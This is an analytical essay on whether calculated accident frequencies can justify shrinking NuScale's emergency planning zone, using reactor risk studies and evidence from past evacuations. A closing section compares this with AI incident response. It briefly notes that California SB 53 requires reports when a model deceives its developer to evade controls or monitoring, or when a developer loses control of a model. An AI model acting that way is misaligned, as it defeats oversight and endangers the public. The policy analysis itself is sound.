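NuScale's method and the NRC's 2023 rule both let an applicant leave an accident out of the zone calculation if it is rare enough. NuScale's cut-off is one in ten million per module per year. Nobody can observe a frequency that low, so applicants have to calculate it. If they underestimate it, they may leave out the accident for which an offsite plan would be most useful.

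### What operating experience can establish

Suppose reactors of one type run for N reactor-years without damaging a core. If accidents occur at random with a constant yearly frequency λ, the chance of seeing none is exp(−λN). That chance falls to 5 percent when λN is about 3. The highest frequency that fits the record at 95 percent confidence is therefore:

*upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ N*

Confirming an accident frequency of one in ten million per reactor-year would take about 30 million reactor-years without an accident. A thousand plants with 12 modules each would take 2,500 years to accumulate that much operation. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, reports that the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. Even if no core damage had occurred in that time, the record would have shown only that it happens less than about once in 5,000 reactor-years.

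Operating experience can cast doubt on a very low frequency much sooner than it can confirm one. If a reactor design with a claimed core damage frequency of one in ten million per reactor-year had a core damage accident within its first 10,000 reactor-years, either the claim was wrong or something with a chance of about one in 1,000 had happened.

Statisticians can get a tighter bound by assuming something about the frequency before they look at the data, but the bound then depends on that assumption. No US plant has had a large early release, one that escapes before an evacuation can take effect, in about 3,840 reactor-years. The rule above gives an upper bound of one per 1,300 reactor-years. In an NRC report, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) get one per 10,000 from the same record. They warn that such estimates are especially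 uncertain when there have been no accidents.

Developers reach much lower figures by combining the failure rates of individual parts. If each of three safety systems fails once in 100 years and the failures are independent, all three fail in the same year once in a million years. According to Raju, General Electric made almost exactly this argument in 1966. Data on individual parts are fairly good, and Siu and colleagues report that NRC studies of selected components found failure rates generally consistent with those in risk assessments.

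It is harder to establish that failures are independent. The Fukushima site in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators, and the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju calculates that if each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

### The record of core damage

The historical frequency depends on which accidents count. The estimates below come from Raju and from the studies that Siu and colleagues collected:

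| Accidents counted | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Eleven reactors, including early and experimental ones | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Eight commercial reactors, with Fukushima's three counted separately | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same list, with Fukushima counted once | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, counted once each | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| US plants only: Three Mile Island | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

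Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the total reactor-years. That is right for a rate per reactor, but the statistical test assumes that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three accidents. Raju's list also includes two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France, one of which involved 50 kilograms of fuel. Risk assessments generally use "core damage" to mean widespread damage, which is a reason to use a shorter list.

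Recent risk assessments of US plants give core damage frequencies from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. At that average, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17 percent, so Three Mile Island does not contradict the calculations. If the same average applied worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents by 2012 would be about 4 percent, and the chance of six or more about one in 7,000. Whether the record is surprising or inconsistent with the calculated figures therefore depends largely on which list of accidents is used.

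Siu and colleagues object to pooling the accident records of the world's reactors, because plants differ in design, site and regulation, and owners improve them after accidents. They still see some value in comparing the pooled accident rate with calculated frequencies, since a large gap should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

Raju also compared the record with vendors' figures for new designs, such as 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for the Westinghouse AP1000. At that frequency, fewer than one accident would be expected in a hundred times the world's operating experience. Raju found that the gap between the record and the vendors' figures remained even after allowing for large improvements in safety over time. The record shows that reactors in general have not been that safe, but it cannot show that the AP1000 figure is wrong, because none of the accidents happened at an AP1000.

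For older plants, calculated and observed accident frequencies differ by roughly a factor of four to ten, depending on the list, which is respectable for such a difficult calculation. But the frequencies claimed for the new designs are a hundred or more times lower, and the method has not been tested against operating experience in that range.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Applied to accident frequencies, their formula is:

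*expected frequency = (1 − e) × f + e × g*

Here f is the calculated frequency, e is the chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and g is the frequency if it does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that f is 10⁻⁹, e is 1 percent and g is 10⁻⁵:

*0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁷*

The expected frequency is a hundred times the calculated one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Another safety system that cut f to 10⁻¹² would hardly change the expected frequency unless it also made a flaw less likely or less harmful.

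The correction matters little at an ordinary plant. If f is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and g is 10⁻³, a 1 percent chance of a flaw raises the expected frequency only to about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

Ord and colleagues argue that when f is already extremely low, almost any alternative is higher, in reply to the objection that an unknown error could just as easily make the true frequency lower. Another objection is that no evidence could ever settle the matter because every argument might be flawed. They answer that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong.

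A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows e or g. With f at 10⁻⁹, plausible-looking choices give very different answers:

| Chance of a serious flaw | g = 10⁻⁶ | g = 10⁻⁵ | g = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The formula therefore does not prove that a small reactor needs an offsite plan, since core damage once in ten million years would still be very rare. In the bottom-right cell of the table, though, core damage is only five times less frequent than the Reactor Safety Study estimated for 1970s plants.

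As evidence about error rates, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They also cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations. Neither figure transfers easily to a reactor analysis that regulators spend years checking, and many errors in such an analysis would not change its conclusion.

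Nuclear analysts have calculated very different accident frequencies for plants of the same design. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared Wolf Creek in Kansas with Callaway in Missouri, which share a standardized design, and reported that some events were calculated to be 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. The calculated accident frequency at Watts Bar in Tennessee was originally about 13 times that at Sequoyah, a plant of the same design with the same owner. Recalculation reduced the ratio to about two. Real differences in equipment or operation may explain part of such gaps, but the large change at Watts Bar suggests that much of the original gap came from the analysis.

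### What risk assessments leave out

Analysts can include only the accidents they think of, and the list has grown over time. According to Siu and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study treated the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama only cursorily. Detailed fire models came later. A 1990 French study found that, under some conditions, core damage could be about as frequent during shutdown as at full power, which prompted the NRC to study shutdown accidents at US plants.

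NuScale's assessment covers both. Its remaining gaps and weak points appear in the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*, the staff's review of the 50-megawatt design, and in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020):

- Extreme external events can disable several systems at once. Besides leaving earthquakes out of its total, NuScale assumed that operators would stop refueling and shut down in time in 90 percent of external floods.
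- NuScale set the factors linking failures in different modules by engineering judgment. The committee added that other modules can also raise the risk to each one, through shared systems, greater stress on operators, and construction work beside running reactors.
- Human error matters most during refueling, when a crane carries a module with the fuel inside. NuScale put the chance of dropping it at one in ten million per lift. An industry study of storage casks gave a figure 50 times higher.
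- About 73 percent of the calculated core damage scenarios at full power involve an emergency cooling system that works only partly. Its valves are unique to NuScale and have no operating history.

Siu and colleagues note that published uncertainty ranges generally leave out security-related accidents, such as those caused by sabotage. An attacker can deliberately disable systems that analysts consider unlikely to fail at the same time.

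The crane shows how much one input can matter. Dropped modules dominate NuScale's total core damage frequency of 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. With the industry study's figure, the total would rise to more than 4 × 10⁻⁶, still within the NRC's goal of 10⁻⁴ but far above the cut-off for the zone. NuScale's reasons for its lower figure include lifting equipment designed specifically for the modules. It also calculates that the pool would hold back enough radioactive material to prevent a large release.

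### The boron problem in NuScale's reactor

In early 2020, late in the NRC's review of the design, the advisory committee pointed out an accident that NuScale had not considered in its risk assessment. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses into nearly pure water.

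In a NuScale module, hot water rises through a central column above the core, called the riser, and cooler water returns through a ring around it, called the downcomer. If the water level falls below the top of the riser, this circulation stops and condensed steam gradually dilutes the water in the downcomer. Although the core remains covered and looks safe, the chain reaction could restart and damage the fuel if something quickly pushes the diluted water into the core.

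NuScale had already estimated the core damage frequency during operation at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per module-year, or about once in 3 billion years of operating one module. An outside expert panel had reviewed the risk assessment, and NuScale had checked it against industry standards. In June 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that the large margins between the estimates and the NRC's safety goals "cannot be substantiated at this time". The committee said it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until NuScale resolved the boron problem.

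#### The design change and the dissent

NuScale changed the design so that the emergency cooling system would start earlier, before the water in the downcomer became too dilute, and added holes in the riser to let water mix when the level fell. Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* reports that committee member Jose March-Leuba criticized an early version of the fix because ten valves all had to work, calling them "10 single failure points".

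Shanlai Lu, an NRC engineer, thought the changes solved only the first half of the problem. After emergency cooling starts, the water level settles below the new holes and dilution continues. Operators trying to restore the reactor to normal might then inject water and push the diluted water into the core. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, estimated the frequency by multiplying three figures:

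1. Emergency cooling starts at least once in 1,000 years.
2. The water contains enough boron for dilution to be dangerous during about a third of each fuel cycle.
3. Operators inject water wrongly between once in 100 and once in 1,000 such events.

If every such mistake damages the core, these inputs give a core damage frequency of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Lu's stated range extends ten times higher, to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, but that figure holds only if emergency cooling starts about once a century. Even the lowest figure is about a thousand times NuScale's estimate for an operating reactor and above the cut-off of one in ten million per year, so this accident would have counted toward the size of the zone.

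Lu traced the omission to an early exercise in which experts ranked the physical processes that mattered. Because dilution was not properly addressed there, it was also missing from the accident sequences, the risk assessment and the analysis of the core. Comparing these analyses could not have revealed the omission because they all started from the same incomplete list.

#### The NRC's answer

Lu's supervisor agreed that the original risk assessment had not considered boron dilution, but disagreed that the revised design was unsafe. The NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation* explains that operators would have to take several deliberate steps, contrary to the procedures a future plant would have. Boiling would also mix the water in and above the core. For the most dangerous kind of surge, four things would have to go wrong together:

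- A small pipe break occurs.
- The control rods fail to enter the core, and operators cannot insert them by other means.
- The emergency cooling valves fail, yet the pressure still drops.
- Operators inject water into the riser much faster than normal.

NRC staff also calculated what would happen if operators mistakenly flooded the containment. They expressed the effect on the chain reaction in dollars, where one dollar is the point at which power can surge almost instantly. The diluted water would take about 77 seconds to add each dollar. The fuel responds to a change in power within about five to seven seconds, so its rising temperature would slow the reaction before a damaging surge could develop.

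This answer is strong because it does not depend on how often operators make the mistake. But the NRC acknowledged that the accident would "likely be a dominant risk contributor" if it damaged the core. NuScale's very low total calculated accident frequency therefore depends on the NRC staff being right about mixing and heating.

The staff found that no known significant contributor to risk was still missing from the risk assessment, and concluded that the design met the safety goals. NuScale updated its model for the design changes, and its estimate stayed very low. The advisory committee supported certification but asked to review the recovery strategy and the updated risk assessment later, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*.

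In the October 2020 memorandum *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, March-Leuba argued that the NRC should review recovery scenarios before licensing a plant, once the rest of the plant and its procedures were complete. Most of these scenarios had not been evaluated, as far as March-Leuba knew. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC again referred to potentially risk-significant items left over from the design review when it reviewed NuScale's zone-sizing method two years later.

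The case gives reason to trust the NRC's review, which found the problem before anyone built the reactor. It gives much less reason to trust a figure like one in 3 billion, because NuScale had published that figure without considering an accident that might have accounted for most of the total frequency.

### Which replies answer model error

Tests with deliberately pessimistic inputs can support low estimates. When NRC staff assumed that every operator action in NuScale's model failed, the core damage frequency rose a hundredfold but stayed within the safety goal. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on optimistic assumptions about those actions. The test does not cover harmful actions missing from the model, such as injecting water after the boron has become diluted.

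Safety margins are a better answer for some decisions. Even Lu's highest estimate meets the NRC's goal for core damage, and NuScale's figure could be 100,000 times too low and still meet it. But that margin does not establish that an accident's frequency is below one in ten million. An applicant who uses that cut-off needs the estimate to be accurate in a range that the NRC did not have to rely on when it certified the design.

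Formal uncertainty analysis is weakest at accounting for model error. Siu and colleagues explain that published uncertainty ranges usually cover only uncertainty in a model's inputs, and the NRC staff made the same point about NuScale's ranges. The 95th-percentile check in NuScale's method therefore cannot detect that the model has left something out, such as boron dilution.

Passive safety features may reduce both the chance of a flaw and its consequences. The advisory committee agreed that the low estimates reflect a real effort to remove hazards found in older designs. These are reasons to expect a lower g than at a large plant, but they do not establish how much lower.

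Physical limits on the release, such as NuScale's small core and its pool, are the best answer to doubts about a very low calculated accident frequency, because they can apply no matter what starts the accident. For accidents in which the containment holds, NuScale assumed that all the core's iodine entered the containment at once and that none settled inside it. NRC staff estimated that assuming no settling gave a hundredfold margin by itself.

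This reply also provides the kind of independent argument Ord and colleagues recommend. If the frequency analysis and the release analysis each have a 1 percent chance of being seriously wrong, and their errors are independent, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are. A second frequency calculation from the same list of accidents would not give the same protection.

The limits must also hold in severe accidents, and NuScale's risk assessment treated every accident that bypasses the containment during operation as a large release. If an applicant can show that the dose beyond the site boundary stays low even in such an accident, the case for a small zone no longer depends on knowing how rare the accident is.

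## How evacuations have gone with and without an advance plan

The NRC believes that counties beside a plant whose emergency planning zone ends at the site boundary could protect people under their general disaster plans, while FEMA expects such a response to be poorly coordinated. No accident at a small modular reactor has tested either view, but officials elsewhere have had to improvise large evacuations.

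Past evacuations bear on whether people should evacuate at all, how far from the plant an evacuation should extend, and whether officials should prepare in advance. Both sides tend to treat these three questions as one. If hospital patients die because of an evacuation, that is a reason to keep such patients where they are or to move them more carefully, and both require preparation.

### Three Mile Island: conflicting advice

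When the accident at Three Mile Island began on March 28, 1979, local evacuation plans extended at most five miles from the plant. Two days later, NRC officials in Washington misinterpreted a high radiation reading taken above the plant and recommended an evacuation. State radiation officials disagreed. Governor Dick Thornburgh first advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

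Only a few thousand people fitted that description, but a telephone survey for the NRC later indicated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles had left. Meanwhile, the counties hurriedly drew up evacuation plans for a ten-mile radius and then a twenty-mile radius, an area with about 650,000 people and 13 hospitals. The counties never had to use these plans, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

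Little radioactivity escaped, and most people who left did not need to. Researchers disagree about why they went. Dotson and Jones of Sandia National Laboratories review the dispute in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Identification and Analysis of Factors Affecting Emergency Evacuations* (2005). Lindell and Barnes asked 137 undergraduates what they would do after a release of radiation or of dioxin, and concluded that confusing, conflicting information explained part of the evacuation. Zeigler and Johnson, who surveyed residents near the Shoreham plant in New York, wanted a larger zone because they expected people beyond ten miles to leave too and delay those closer in. Sorensen replied that people would weigh the danger much as they do in other emergencies.

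Students' guesses about their own behavior are weak evidence, but the conflicting advice is well established. Officials could have agreed beforehand on who would advise the public and who would check the measurements, whatever the size of the zone.

### Mississauga: a city evacuated at short notice

The most encouraging improvised evacuation took place later in 1979 in Mississauga, a Canadian city beside Toronto. Just before midnight on November 10, a freight train carrying propane and chlorine derailed there. Propane cars exploded and a damaged chlorine car leaked. Officials first evacuated the streets nearest the wreck, then enlarged the area in stages over the next day. More than 200,000 people left, including the patients of three hospitals. Nobody died, and residents were home within a week.

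Nobody had prepared for an evacuation as large as Mississauga's, but the regional police had a general disaster plan and used it. A county beside a plant whose emergency planning zone ends at the site boundary would have the same kind of plan. The Mississauga evacuation therefore supports the NRC's view that such plans can expand quickly. It involved more people than lived within 14 miles of the Clinch River site.

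The evacuation was easier because people could see the fire, most families were at home together, and the danger came from a few railroad cars in a known place. Once crews had dealt with the chlorine, everyone could return. After a reactor accident, people cannot see the plume, and contaminated ground may keep them away for years.

### Fifty large evacuations in the United States

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, NRC staff reviewed the basis for emergency planning, found no systematic government study of whether evacuations work, and commissioned one from Sandia. Dotson and Jones identified 230 evacuations of at least 1,000 people on the US mainland between January 1990 and June 2003. They ranked these by how hard each would have tested local responders, then chose 50 from the top 100. Thirty-three of the 50 followed technological accidents such as chemical spills, 14 followed natural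 disasters, and three followed deliberate acts; none involved radiation.

The researchers interviewed responders, using a questionnaire of more than 80 questions. They counted the areas in which each evacuation ran into problems, out of seven:

- deciding to evacuate
- emergency communications
- notifying responders and officials
- the public's behavior
- traffic
- law enforcement
- letting people return

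Of the 50 evacuations, 16 had no problems, 21 had problems in one area, eight in two, and five in three or more. Dotson and Jones concluded that all 50 had saved lives. The only evacuees who died on the way out were 19 people fleeing a 1991 wildfire through steep, narrow streets in the hills near Berkeley, California. People outside the official evacuation area also left in 18 cases, but they slowed traffic in only five.

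#### What the comparison can support

Responders had planned their command arrangements in advance in 76 percent of the cases and improvised them in 24 percent. Dotson and Jones found no statistical link between this difference and the number of problems. The result is only limited evidence in favor of improvisation, because almost all the communities had prepared in some way. Forty-seven of the 50 had a written emergency plan, including at least nine of the 12 that improvised their command, and all 50 had trained their responders.

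The results suggest that a general plan can be enough to evacuate people. Only 12 percent of respondents said their plans met the federal criteria for nuclear plants, and only one plan included an evacuation time estimate.

Where residents knew little about how they would receive a warning, 60 percent of evacuations had problems in two or more areas, compared with about 18 percent where residents knew more. A site-boundary zone removes the duty to provide a public alert system and advance information. Small oversights also mattered. After an ammonia leak in Morro Bay, California, responders went door to door giving instructions in English in a largely Spanish-speaking neighborhood. In 13 cases, responders had radios on different frequencies.

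#### How far the results apply to radiation

The evacuations for technological accidents covered a median area of 7.8 square kilometers, equal to a circle about one mile in radius. The largest covered the area of a circle three miles in radius. These evacuations are a fair comparison for a small reactor if dangerous doses stay within a mile or two of it, but they are a poor guide to evacuating everyone within ten miles, an area about 11 times that of the largest evacuation.

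The number of problems is also a crude measure of harm. By that measure, a wildfire evacuation in Mims, Florida, with one injury, went worse than the Berkeley evacuation, with 19 deaths. The researchers did not follow evacuees afterward to see whether moving had damaged their health.

Researchers working for the NRC later studied 11 incidents that affected 14 nuclear planning zones but were unrelated to the plants. Responders said that parts of the nuclear plans had helped in many of them. This is testimony rather than a measured effect, but it suggests that some of the money spent on a reactor's zone also helps protect people from floods and chemical fires.

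### Fukushima: zones that grew faster than the plans

According to the National Academies' *Lessons Learned*, Japan's offsite arrangements in 2011 had much in common with those in the United States, including designated planning zones and dose guides. But the zones reached only about five or six miles. At the meeting described in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, the surgeon Toyoaki Sawano recalled that there had been no plans for a release as large as the one that year.

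On March 11, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. That evening the government told people within 3 kilometers to leave. It extended the distance to 10 kilometers early on March 12 and to 20 kilometers (about 12 miles) that evening. On March 15 it told people between 20 and 30 kilometers away to stay indoors. In April it ordered people to leave heavily contaminated places farther away. More than 150,000 people had to move, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*.

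During the Fukushima Daiichi accident, officials could expand the evacuation zone within hours, but they could not find beds, nurses and suitable vehicles that fast. *Case study of medical evacuation before and after the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant accident* reports that only one of the four hospitals within 20 kilometers had an evacuation plan, though all four should have had one and practiced it. Futaba Hospital was 4.6 kilometers from the reactors, inside the existing planning zone. Rescuers first took its patients to a general evacuation center with healthy citizens. *Importance of individualized disaster preparedness for hospitalized or institutionalized patients* reports that 39 of 338 patients died during the evacuation. The likely causes include too few staff, failed communications and very long journeys.

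The Japanese military moved patients from hospitals 20 to 30 kilometers from the plant with no reported deaths, according to *Emergency hospital evacuation from a hospital within 5 km radius of Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant*. But among inpatients who left selected hospitals in the affected area between March 15 and 26, 48 percent had died by the end of the year. Many were already gravely ill, and there is no comparison group, so the figure does not show how many deaths the move caused.

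#### The nursing homes of Minamisoma

Better evidence comes from Minamisoma, a city whose nursing homes stood between 20 and 30 kilometers from the plant. The government had told people there to shelter, but the homes evacuated anyway because they feared radiation and were running short of food, fuel and medicine. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, followed the residents of five homes. Deaths rose from about 15 to 40 per 100 residents per year, but the increase varied widely:

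| Home | Government support for the move | Continuity of care | Risk of death after the disaster, relative to before (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Poor | 2.9 (1.7–4.8) |
| 2 | No | Poor | 2.4 (1.2–4.7) |
| 3 | No | Poor | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
| 4 | Yes | Good | 2.4 (1.5–3.8) |
| 5 | Yes | Good | 0.8 (0.3–1.8) |

The residents of homes 1, 2 and 3 arrived at places that had not prepared for them. They slept on thin floor mattresses, and medical supplies stopped for three days. Home 5 moved its residents once, with government help, and had no measurable increase in deaths. Home 4 also had help but did about as badly as home 2. Home 5 was a rehabilitation center with its own medical service, while home 4 cared for people who were often in and out of the hospital. With only five homes, Nomura and colleagues could not separate the effect of preparation from that of the residents' health.

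They found that the first move carried about twice the risk of later ones and that distance made no measurable difference. For frail people, being moved at all and the conditions on arrival apparently mattered more than the distance.

The residents of Homes 1, 2 and 3 did not leave until March 19, eight days after the earthquake. The NRC has cited ten hours as a reasonable time for officials to respond without an advance plan, but in Minamisoma eight days were not enough to prepare for the residents' arrival. The earthquake and tsunami had disrupted the whole region, which made the task much harder than it would be after a nuclear accident alone.

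A written plan would not necessarily have helped. In 2006, 54 of the 59 municipalities in Fukushima Prefecture reported having evacuation strategies for elderly people. The strategies were supposed to cover support at the destination and coordination between agencies, yet some homes evacuated without coordinating with the prefecture.

#### Comparing the move with the radiation

Nomura and colleagues studied only homes that evacuated, so they could not separate deaths caused by the move from deaths caused by the disaster itself. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation … Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, compared three of the Minamisoma homes with two in nearby Soma that did not evacuate. In the 90 days after the disaster, residents died at about two and a half times the earlier rate in the homes that stayed and about eight times the earlier rate in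 those that evacuated.

They then estimated the life expectancy lost by the 191 residents who moved, and compared it with what residents and 184 staff would have lost to radiation under other choices:

| Course of action | Loss counted | Person-days lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave on March 22, close to what happened | Residents' deaths from the evacuation | 11,000 |
| Leave on June 20, with care ready at the destination | Radiation only | 27 |
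| Stay and receive 2 rem in the first year | Radiation only | 1,100 |
| Stay and receive 10 rem in the first year | Radiation only | 5,800 |

The hurried move shortened residents' lives by an average of about 58 days. If they had stayed and received 10 rem, the group would have lost about half as many days of life in total. The June figure leaves out any deaths from the later move itself, so it understates the harm of waiting.

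For these residents, leaving in March was a mistake. But the managers, unlike the researchers, could not know how much more radioactivity would escape, and staying without food or medicine was also dangerous. For residents to shelter for three months, someone would have had to arrange deliveries and find staff willing to remain.

### How much harm evacuation does elsewhere

The NRC has also sponsored research on the dangers of moving people after many kinds of disaster. Adams, MacMillan and colleagues (2021), in *Nonradiological Health Consequences from Evacuation and Relocation*, searched more than 1,200 papers and combined the results of 82. All 14 health effects they examined were more common among displaced people, and the difference was statistically significant for nine.

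Adams, MacMillan and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analysis on the Health Effects Resulting from Evacuation or Relocation*, estimate that the odds of death were 1.76 times as high for displaced people as for people who stayed, with a 95 percent range of 1.49 to 2.09. The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. About 4 percent of the displaced people in these studies died. In a group with that death rate, an odds ratio of 1.76 would imply a death rate of about 2.3 percent among similar people who stayed.

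Those figures do not apply to the general public. Only eight of the 82 papers covered deaths, and these often concerned hospitals and homes for the elderly. In presenting *Nonradiological Health Consequences from Evacuation and Relocation*, Adams and Smith (2021) also cautioned that researchers had not established that evacuation or relocation caused every effect. People who leave may differ from those who stay, or may have lived where the disaster was worse.

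Staying can also be unsafe. Researchers told the Senate Aging Committee that among 36,389 nursing home residents exposed to four hurricanes on the US Gulf Coast, deaths and hospitalizations rose whether the residents evacuated or sheltered. There were 277 more deaths than expected within 30 days.

The combined results mainly concern whether to evacuate and how many people to move. Adams and colleagues compared displaced people with people who stayed, rather than prepared evacuations with improvised ones, so their results cannot show how much harm a plan prevents. Adams and Smith asked whether officials should displace fewer people, avoid long evacuations and use sheltering more, but they did not suggest that officials stop preparing.

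### The petition to do more good than harm

In June 2020, Thomas McKenna petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure that protective actions in a severe reactor emergency would probably do more good than harm. The agency announced in a July 2025 Federal Register notice, *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency*, that it would consider his proposals.

McKenna argued that the NRC's advice rested on old studies that predicted larger releases and ignored the health effects of moving people. The petition estimated that displacement after a general emergency, the most serious level, was declared might kill 12 times as many members of the public as the radiation would. It also estimated that relocating people because projected doses exceeded the EPA's guides might cause 24 to 600 deaths for each radiation death it prevented.

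The NRC did not adopt those ratios, and wrote that deaths from displacement are hard to estimate precisely. But it agreed that long displacement may kill more people than radiation, especially among the elderly, and that its guidance does not explicitly consider this. It rejected the claim that its guidance would lead to excessive evacuations. It said it would consider adding the principle of doing more good than harm to its regulations, and it used a similar argument in its July 2026 proposal.

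Only five organizations and individuals commented on the petition. The Nuclear Energy Institute generally supported it, while the group Beyond Nuclear generally opposed it. One objection was that the changes would weaken defense in depth. The NRC answered that better protective actions would leave emergency planning in place as an independent layer of defense. It also said that its planning basis keeps the requirements for emergency plans "effective regardless of the accident probability". That principle is hard to reconcile with leaving accidents out of the zone calculation because they are rare.

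McKenna petitioned for new risk studies and for guidance to help officials and the public weigh radiation against the dangers of moving, both while planning and during an accident. These remedies would require preparation. A county official with no advance plan would have to weigh those risks for the first time during a release.

### How a plan changes the case for evacuating

Evacuation makes sense for a person if the radiation risk it avoids exceeds the risk of moving. Considering deaths alone, the two are equal when:

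*dose avoided = chance that moving kills the person ÷ chance of death per rem*

Suppose each rem adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer, which is close to the figure radiation authorities use for a whole population. The risks of moving below are invented:

| Who moves, and how | Chance that the move is fatal | Dose at which the risks are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy residents | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 rem |
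| Frail patients, improvised move | 1 in 50 | 40 rem |
| Frail patients, prepared move | 1 in 200 | 10 rem |

A healthy family should leave to avoid a fairly small dose, while a frail patient nearby may be safer indoors. The difference is probably larger than the table shows, because many very old people would die of something else before a radiation-induced cancer developed. Evacuating everyone inside a circle at once is therefore a crude policy, and deaths from evacuation are a good reason to move fewer people and to move them shorter distances.

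Preparation lowers the risk of moving people, so it also affects who should be evacuated. In the example, a dose of 20 rem justifies moving frail patients if a hospital elsewhere is ready for them, but not if they would end up on the floor of a school. Those who stay also need prompt instructions, medicine, and staff who have agreed to remain, so an area may need a detailed plan even if officials plan to evacuate few people.

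US nursing homes must already keep evacuation plans, although Nomura and colleagues note that compliance is uneven. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, even good plans for individual homes could fail when services broke down across a region. County and state officials have to decide which homes get the available ambulances and which should keep their residents indoors and receive extra staff, because no home can settle this for the others in its own plan.

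## What the precedent implies for AI incident response

AI developers also divide their safety work between preventing failures and responding to them. They try to prevent failures by training a model to behave well, testing it, and confining it to a sandbox (a sealed computing environment). Responding means detecting a failure, reporting it, shutting the system down and helping outsiders protect themselves. A developer who followed the reactor argument would show that a serious failure is very unlikely, then ask to do less detection, reporting and planning for outsiders' protection.

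The reactor precedent supports a narrower request than a full exemption from incident response. Under the NRC's 2023 rule, a plant whose emergency planning zone ends at the site boundary is exempt from most offsite planning. Its operators must still recognize an accident, notify responders and make the plant safe, however low the calculated accident frequency.

Writers on AI policy have drawn on nuclear emergency planning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines whether the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, cites the agreement between FEMA and the NRC on radiological emergencies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites the NRC's incident investigation program and a history of Three Mile Island. The comparison between a site-boundary zone and a reduced response to AI failures is extrapolated from the reactor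 cases and does not describe an actual request from an AI developer.

### Reporting duties and low estimates of risk

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

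- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as a "foreseeable and material" one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
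- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke deception do not count.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

A developer cannot escape these duties by judging its model safe, because California's law applies based on computing power and revenue. The framework applies safeguards "based on the results of assessments", so a company that finds little risk may need fewer of them, but the response requirement has no such condition. California therefore allows a low estimate of risk to reduce prevention but not response, whereas the NRC's 2023 rule allows it to reduce the response outside the plant.

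The developer's judgment still matters in some cases. A deceptive model triggers a report only if its behavior shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to decide whether it does. A developer might also argue that it could not have foreseen an accident its analysis had dismissed, which would work much like a frequency cut-off. But foreseeability usually depends on what a reasonable person would have expected, so the developer's own estimate would not settle whether the accident was foreseeable.

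The law also leaves the quality of the response largely to the company. A large developer can change its framework by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days, without a regulator's approval.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk, but the developer may argue that its model does not. If the European Commission agrees, that reporting duty no longer applies. This is the closest counterpart to a site-boundary zone, which also requires a public authority to accept the argument that risk is low.

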